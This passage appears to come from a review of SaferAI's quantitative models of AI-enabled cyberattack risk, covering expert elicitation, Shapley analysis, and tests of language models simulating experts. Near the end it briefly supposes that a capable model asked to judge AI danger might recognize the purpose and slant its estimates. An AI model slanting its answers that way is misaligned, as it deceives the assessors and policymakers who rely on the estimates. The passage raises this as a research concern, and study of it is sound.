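A Monte Carlo simulation then makes many thousands of random draws. In each one, it picks one expert, takes a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. Using the same expert for every factor matters because people who expect AI to help with one part of an attack often expect it to help with the others. In an invented example, one of two experts thinks AI doubles all four factors and the other thinks it changes nothing. Drawing from one expert at a time gives a sixteenfold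 increase half the time and no increase otherwise, for an average of 8.5. Choosing an expert separately for each factor would give an average of only about 5.1 and hide the extent of their disagreement.

To find out which factors drive an increase, the authors use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. This means switching the factors from baseline to uplifted one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each adds. Because the model multiplies its factors, the authors work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The order then makes no difference, and each factor's contribution is the logarithm of its own increase.

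In another invented example, AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the probability of success by 2 and damage by 1.1. Risk rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2 × 2 × 1.1 = 3.96. The logarithms are about 0.41, 0.18, 0.69 and 0.10, so their shares of the total are about 29%, 13%, 50% and 7%. If a factor falls, its share is negative, and the authors scale the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%.

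The calculation averages each factor separately. When experts disagree as sharply as the two in the earlier example, the shares divide the increase of 5.1 rather than the simulation's 8.5. They are best read as a guide to which factors matter most.

### What nine experts thought

Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. They estimated uplift only for small-business ransomware, and language models simulating experts supplied the figures for the other eight scenarios. The ransomware model had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of figures with reasons. They did this in both rounds of the IDEA protocol, and people with strong forecasting records led the discussion between rounds. SaferAI put the cost at about $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

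The experts thought that risk rises with AI capability, and they became less certain of their estimates as capability rose. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This is partly because a probability of 80% has little room to rise, while a count has no upper limit. In the combined result, the average increase in risk is higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, because a minority of very high values pulls it up. A policymaker who saw only the average would get a poor idea of what most of the panel's estimates imply.

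In discussion, the experts gave reasons for their disagreement about quantities. Some argued that people stay out of the ransomware business because they lack money for a deposit and a reputation that makes their threats credible, not because they lack technical skill. They said AI supplies neither the money nor the reputation. Others thought that new groups could do without an established gang, especially where the law is weak. On the number of attempts, experts agreed that AI could save a great deal of time, but some doubted that criminals would use it to attack more often, since more attacks attract more police attention.

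The authors also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, which would be sensible if everyone had the same information. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their confidence and others hardly did. This measures consistency with the group, not accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. Two experts' answers suggest lapses of attention. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and the other gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

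Estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench. Experts may learn more about real attacks from real vulnerabilities than from puzzles, which would support the pilot's conclusion that adding more puzzles won't close the inference gap. But the five BountyBench tasks may just span a wider range of difficulty, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

SaferAI also used the panel's estimates to identify which steps stop attackers most often. It measured each step by the negative logarithm of its probability of success, as a share of the total for the attack. By the baseline figures above, execution accounts for about 25% of the total for the nine technical steps and initial access for about 19%. SaferAI found that without AI, privilege escalation was a bigger obstacle than lateral movement, but that the order reversed with the AI of late 2025. At saturation,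 initial access also became less important relative to both of these steps.

Defenders could use this kind of result to decide where to spend money, but it is fragile. The most likely baseline values, 70% for privilege escalation and 65% for lateral movement, already make lateral movement the bigger obstacle, so the reversal must depend on the spread around those values. The two steps also use different benchmarks, and estimates rise faster on BountyBench, the one used for privilege escalation. The choice of benchmark may therefore have produced some of the shift.

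### Many narrow questions or one broad one

One critic of the models has argued that experts could give a better answer by estimating the total damage directly, particularly if they had a full description of an AI system and not just its benchmark scores. They could then allow for more criminals taking up an attack that pays well, companies improving their defenses after heavy losses, and governments stepping in, all of which a model with fixed factors leaves out. The critic granted that detailed estimates are easier to audit, but thought that people learned much less from multiplying them than from the equivalent exercise for a reactor.

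SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that older research on elicitation favored breaking questions down, and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. Its researchers had seen experts interpret even narrow questions differently, and feared that a broad one would leave each person imagining a different attack. The critic was unimpressed by the argument that narrow questions produce more agreement. If experts agree on every part and still disagree about the total, the critic argued, they must disagree with the model that connects the parts, and using a model chosen by the organizers conceals that disagreement.

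The critic is right that agreement on the parts is no evidence that the total is correct. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges similar problems. Splitting a step into specific routes can leave out possibilities that an expert would have allowed for in a general estimate, and experts may picture different mechanisms for different parts, so the combined figure may not describe a coherent attack. But SaferAI's worry about broad questions is also reasonable, given how differently the pilot's experts understood a fairly simple one. Asking the same panel both ways would at least show how far apart the answers are. SaferAI wanted to do this and use the broad estimates to correct the detailed ones, but had not found the time or money.

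### Missing feedback and missing tests

The models' most important omission is any improvement in defenses, which they hold constant while attackers' AI improves, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools faster. This is plausible for a small firm over the next year, but much less so for estimates at saturation, since an AI system that can find every vulnerability in BountyBench can also find them for the software's maintainers. Like the pilot, the models assume that safeguards have failed. The authors suggest adding a factor for the chance of this, but left it out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards.

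The models also treat the main factors as largely independent once the benchmark scores are known. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success, and the better odds then attract 50% more groups. Risk triples, but a model that ignores the second effect shows it doubling. The authors could link the factors mathematically, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link. Touzet and colleagues criticize earlier attempts to quantify AI risk for neglecting dependencies between events, and the criticism applies to these models too.

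Nobody has yet validated the models against real incidents. The methodology paper proposes, among other things, publishing predictions before an uplift study begins and looking for changes in security companies' records. These companies could test one model's prediction that, once AI saturates BountyBench, each ransomware group should make noticeably more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. A rise in attacks would not show that AI had caused it, because criminal habits are changing at the same time as AI systems. Finding no rise would count against the model more strongly than a rise would support it. The authors advise against using the exact figures to make decisions until such tests exist.

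### Since publication

Half of the saturated scenario came true in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview achieved a perfect score on Cybench. The authors had put the best AI of late 2025 at about 55%. Their methodology requires benchmarks on which the best systems score well below the maximum, and they prefer benchmarks to uplift studies partly because benchmarks stay useful for longer. Cybench stopped meeting the score requirement within about four months of the papers' publication.

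The estimates for saturation apply only if AI has mastered BountyBench as well as Cybench. In the ransomware model, a perfect Cybench score alone changes five of the ten factors, the five whose benchmark had less effect on the panel's estimates.

SaferAI has since said that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the models. It is working on adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks, records of what AI systems did during evaluations, and reports of real incidents. It has also begun to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SaferAI has chosen a more qualitative approach for loss of control, which has no record of past attacks to use as a baseline.

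## Language models in place of human experts, 2025 to 2026

SaferAI's human panel needed eight weeks and about $10,000 to supply estimates for one attack scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI had a language model simulate the experts. It described its tests of this method in *Technical Report: LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation*, published on its website on December 10, 2025. Quarks is the first author, followed by Alejandro Tlaie Boria, Jakub Kryś, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos.

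According to a related paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experiments in the Quarks-led report suggested that simulated experts give estimates like those of the more cautious human experts. In another related paper, Jackson and colleagues write that the report showed that the estimates are internally coherent and point in a plausible direction, but did not show that they are accurate.

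### How the simulated experts worked

SaferAI wrote five personas, which are descriptions of cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Lorenz and Fritz later adapted them for their own tests, and their versions include a defender with ten years' experience in a security operations center, a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all five of SaferAI's experts. For each risk factor and each level of AI capability, the prompts took it through the same steps:

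1. The model received a persona, the baseline for the risk factor and a description of the hardest benchmark task that the attackers' AI could do.
2. It broke the task into the steps needed to solve it and judged how difficult they were.
3. It reasoned about what this ability would mean for the risk factor and made a first estimate of uplift.
4. It considered a range around the estimate and what that range would imply.
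5. It gave a final estimate and range.

The simulated experts did not discuss their answers, although discussion is the main purpose of the IDEA protocol's second round. SaferAI had tried a second round and found that it made little difference to the quality of the estimates. One human specialist then checked all the uplift values for implausible ones. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates across its scenarios, so this check was more likely to catch absurd figures than moderately wrong ones.

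SaferAI justified the method partly by citing research in which language models made reasonable forecasts of future events. Lorenz and Fritz distinguish such forecasts, which eventually turn out right or wrong, from estimates of the chance that a certain kind of attacker succeeds against a certain kind of target. That chance is a rate under stated assumptions, so no single event can show whether an estimate of it is correct. A good forecasting record is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can estimate these rates well.

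### Comparison with the human panel

SaferAI could directly compare human and simulated experts only on small-business ransomware. For probabilities, such as the chance of breaking into a network, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

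A gap this large can come from much smaller ones because the risk model multiplies its factors. In an invented example, the simulated experts give half the human figure for the number of groups, for attempts per group and for damage, and 6% less for each of five steps in the attack. Their total, as a share of the human total, is

0.5³ × 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.125 × 0.73 ≈ 0.09

The human total is about eleven times as large, although no factor differs by more than twofold. In SaferAI's results, a few very high human estimates also raised the panel's mean, so typical human and simulated answers were probably closer to each other than the means were.

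SaferAI concluded that its simulated experts might systematically underestimate total risk. This conclusion treats the human panel as the standard, but people have made large errors on similar questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists gave a median forecast that was far too high for how well laboratory participants would do with AI. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecaster underestimated progress on Cybench, expecting the best score to reach 62% in 2025, when it reached 82%. The lower simulated estimates could be more accurate than the human ones, but comparing the two can't show which set is closer to the truth.

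The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This is not very reassuring, because one model produced all five sets of answers, and five personas on one model are a poor substitute for five independent experts. Lorenz and Fritz tested how much a persona matters by rerunning the ransomware panel with two other models. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw a summary of the panel's answers, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4.

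The human panel became steadily less certain about total risk as AI capability rose, but the simulated experts did not. Anyone relying on the simulated figures alone would miss that estimates for saturation are more speculative than estimates for current AI.

For some risk factors, the simulated estimates of uplift also fell as the tasks got harder. They should have risen or stayed the same, because the prompt stated that the attackers' AI could do the task described and every easier one. In a risk model meant to translate benchmark scores into harm, a drop like this makes a more capable AI system look safer. SaferAI suggests that the language model may have responded to how relevant a task seemed to the attack, or that it may have judged difficulty more accurately than SaferAI's ranking did. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising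 estimates.

### Results for the nine scenarios

Estimated risk with late-2025 AI was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still at saturation. The two scenarios in which risk fell are both among the eight that use simulated experts. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the Cybench score of 55% assumed for late 2025.

The largest increase with late-2025 AI was in phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts explained that AI could already write personalized emails and gather information about their recipients. For sabotage of a large electric utility, they wrote that current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to saturate the benchmarks probably could.

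SaferAI found no consistent relationship between attackers' skill and the increase in risk. No single risk factor drove the results, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought more frequent attacks would attract the police and require infrastructure that criminals lack. Among the technical steps, execution, initial access and the final impact stage gained most overall, but initial access sometimes became less likely to succeed even where total risk rose.

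Risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by a top state unit and ransomware against large enterprises. The simulated experts gave part of the explanation in their written reasons, where they claimed that current AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. This is hard to believe of a leading state's hackers, who could stop using a tool that got in their way. The simulated experts acknowledged that such a unit could limit the problem.

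The other cause is statistical. Many baseline ranges extended much further above the most likely value than below it, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which can lower the mean. In the small-business ransomware baseline, for example, the most likely number of groups is 10 but the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the number slightly, it might answer 11, with a range of 8 to 14. The mean would then be 11, a fall of 19%, even though the most likely number rose by 10%. If the same thing happened to three factors, estimated risk would fall by almost half.

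The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes any attack less dangerous. The same narrowing probably also made some of the increases smaller, since SaferAI saw it affect individual factors in the data theft, stolen credentials and denial-of-service scenarios. The comparison would have been fairer if the simulated experts had also estimated the baseline.

The paired ransomware scenarios gave no clear sign that AI would let criminals attack larger firms. The estimated number of groups attacking small firms rose with AI, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. But if the small-firm estimates came from the human panel, as SaferAI's account of its method implies, the difference may partly reflect the simulated experts' tendency to give lower counts.

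Simulated experts provided the estimates for both groups in the comparison of small and large electric utilities. The estimated number of attackers rose more for large utilities, but the estimated number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

### Scalable Delphi: predicting benchmark scores

*Scalable Delphi*, which first appeared in February 2026 and has since been revised, is the most detailed test of simulated experts so far. It is not fully independent of SaferAI's work, because Mario Fritz, one of its two authors, also co-wrote the report on the nine cyberattack models.

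Estimates of real attack probabilities can't be checked against known values, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on published scores from Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, the last a benchmark of 1,507 software vulnerabilities. They hid one score at a time, and five personas estimated it from the remaining results and descriptions of the AI systems. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when guessing the average of the other scores.

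Memory doesn't seem to explain this. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall Cybench scores without any other results to work from, their errors were about three to four times as large.

The correlations on BountyBench are less impressive than they look, because AI systems are much better at repairing its vulnerabilities than at finding them. An estimator can achieve a correlation of 0.79 just by giving the average for each type of task. Within each type, Lorenz and Fritz found a correlation of 0.71. The personas' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

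Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than estimating harm. In one example, a persona placed GPT-4o at about 30% because it seemed weaker than systems that scored 60% and 38% but stronger than one that scored 22.5%. Nobody has a comparable list of measured success rates for ransomware groups using different AI systems, so an estimator has to judge how solving a puzzle relates to attacking a company. The pilot's experts were divided over that inference. On CyberGym, the largest errors came where the hidden system had outperformed every system shown, and estimates for saturation also require extrapolating beyond known results.

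Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an estimator with the harder task. They accept that none of their tests can conclusively prove that an estimator is fit for it.

### Scalable Delphi: repeating the human studies

Lorenz and Fritz also gave the models the questions from SaferAI's human studies. On the pilot's malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than GPT-5.1. Both models were closer to group A, which expected more uplift. This conflicts with SaferAI's finding that simulated experts resemble cautious humans, possibly because caution depends on the model used.

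The ransomware study points the same way. Both models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their counts diverged. These are the median estimates for AI that saturates BountyBench, with the product of the two medians in the last row:

| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
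| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's estimates imply almost 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. SaferAI used a single model for eight scenarios, so choosing a different model might have changed some of its results by an order of magnitude.

The models' written reasons don't explain the difference. Both mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a crowded market but gave very different estimates. Across 1,862 human and simulated explanations, the kinds of reasons given explained less than 2% of the variation in estimated uplift beyond what the panel and the question already explained. This weakens one of the main arguments for written reasons, that readers can use them to check an estimate.

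Examining the models' working was more useful on another question. According to the experts' information sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average payment, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Opus 4.1's reasoning traces (the working a model produces before its answer) hinted at this, but its written reasons did not. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

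The second round made the original error worse. One Opus persona had read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after being told the figure was an outlier.

SaferAI's own simulated experts may have misread the question in the same way. The lower starting figure is exactly 70% below the higher one, which matches the largest gap SaferAI reported for quantities, though neither paper establishes the connection. The mistake could not explain the tenfold gap in total risk, because ransoms make up only a fifth of the baseline damage and counting the payment rate twice would reduce damage per attack by about 14%.

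Lorenz and Fritz also tried the method outside cybersecurity, on a 2019 study in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both models' median was about 65 millimeters, roughly half the specialists' figure. Adding measurements made since the original study lowered GPT-5.1's median for 2300 from 1,178 to 941 millimeters. This shows that new evidence can change the estimates, but Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the estimates changed by the right amount.

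The strongest practical argument for simulated experts is that studies using them are quick and cheap to repeat. Repeating the ransomware study took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. At that price, researchers can reword an ambiguous question or compare several models before they rely on an answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models and the first-round spread as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel.

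### Circularity and legitimacy

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were wary of simulated experts because the method is new and has little empirical support, but they still wanted researchers to test it. Few people understand both AI and the relevant field well enough to give meaningful estimates, and their time is expensive.

Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, since it uses language models to judge the danger of language models. The estimates might share the blind spots of the models being assessed, and a more capable model might recognize the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. A human reviewer would struggle to spot a modest slant, because two models can give similar reasons for very different estimates.

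Policymakers may also trust simulated experts less than human ones, even if the two are equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues therefore favor combining them, with people overseeing the automated estimates. They rank comparing models above comparing prompts as a research priority, which fits the evidence from *Scalable Delphi*. They also propose checking parts of a risk model against uplift studies, which could test human and simulated estimates against the same measured result.
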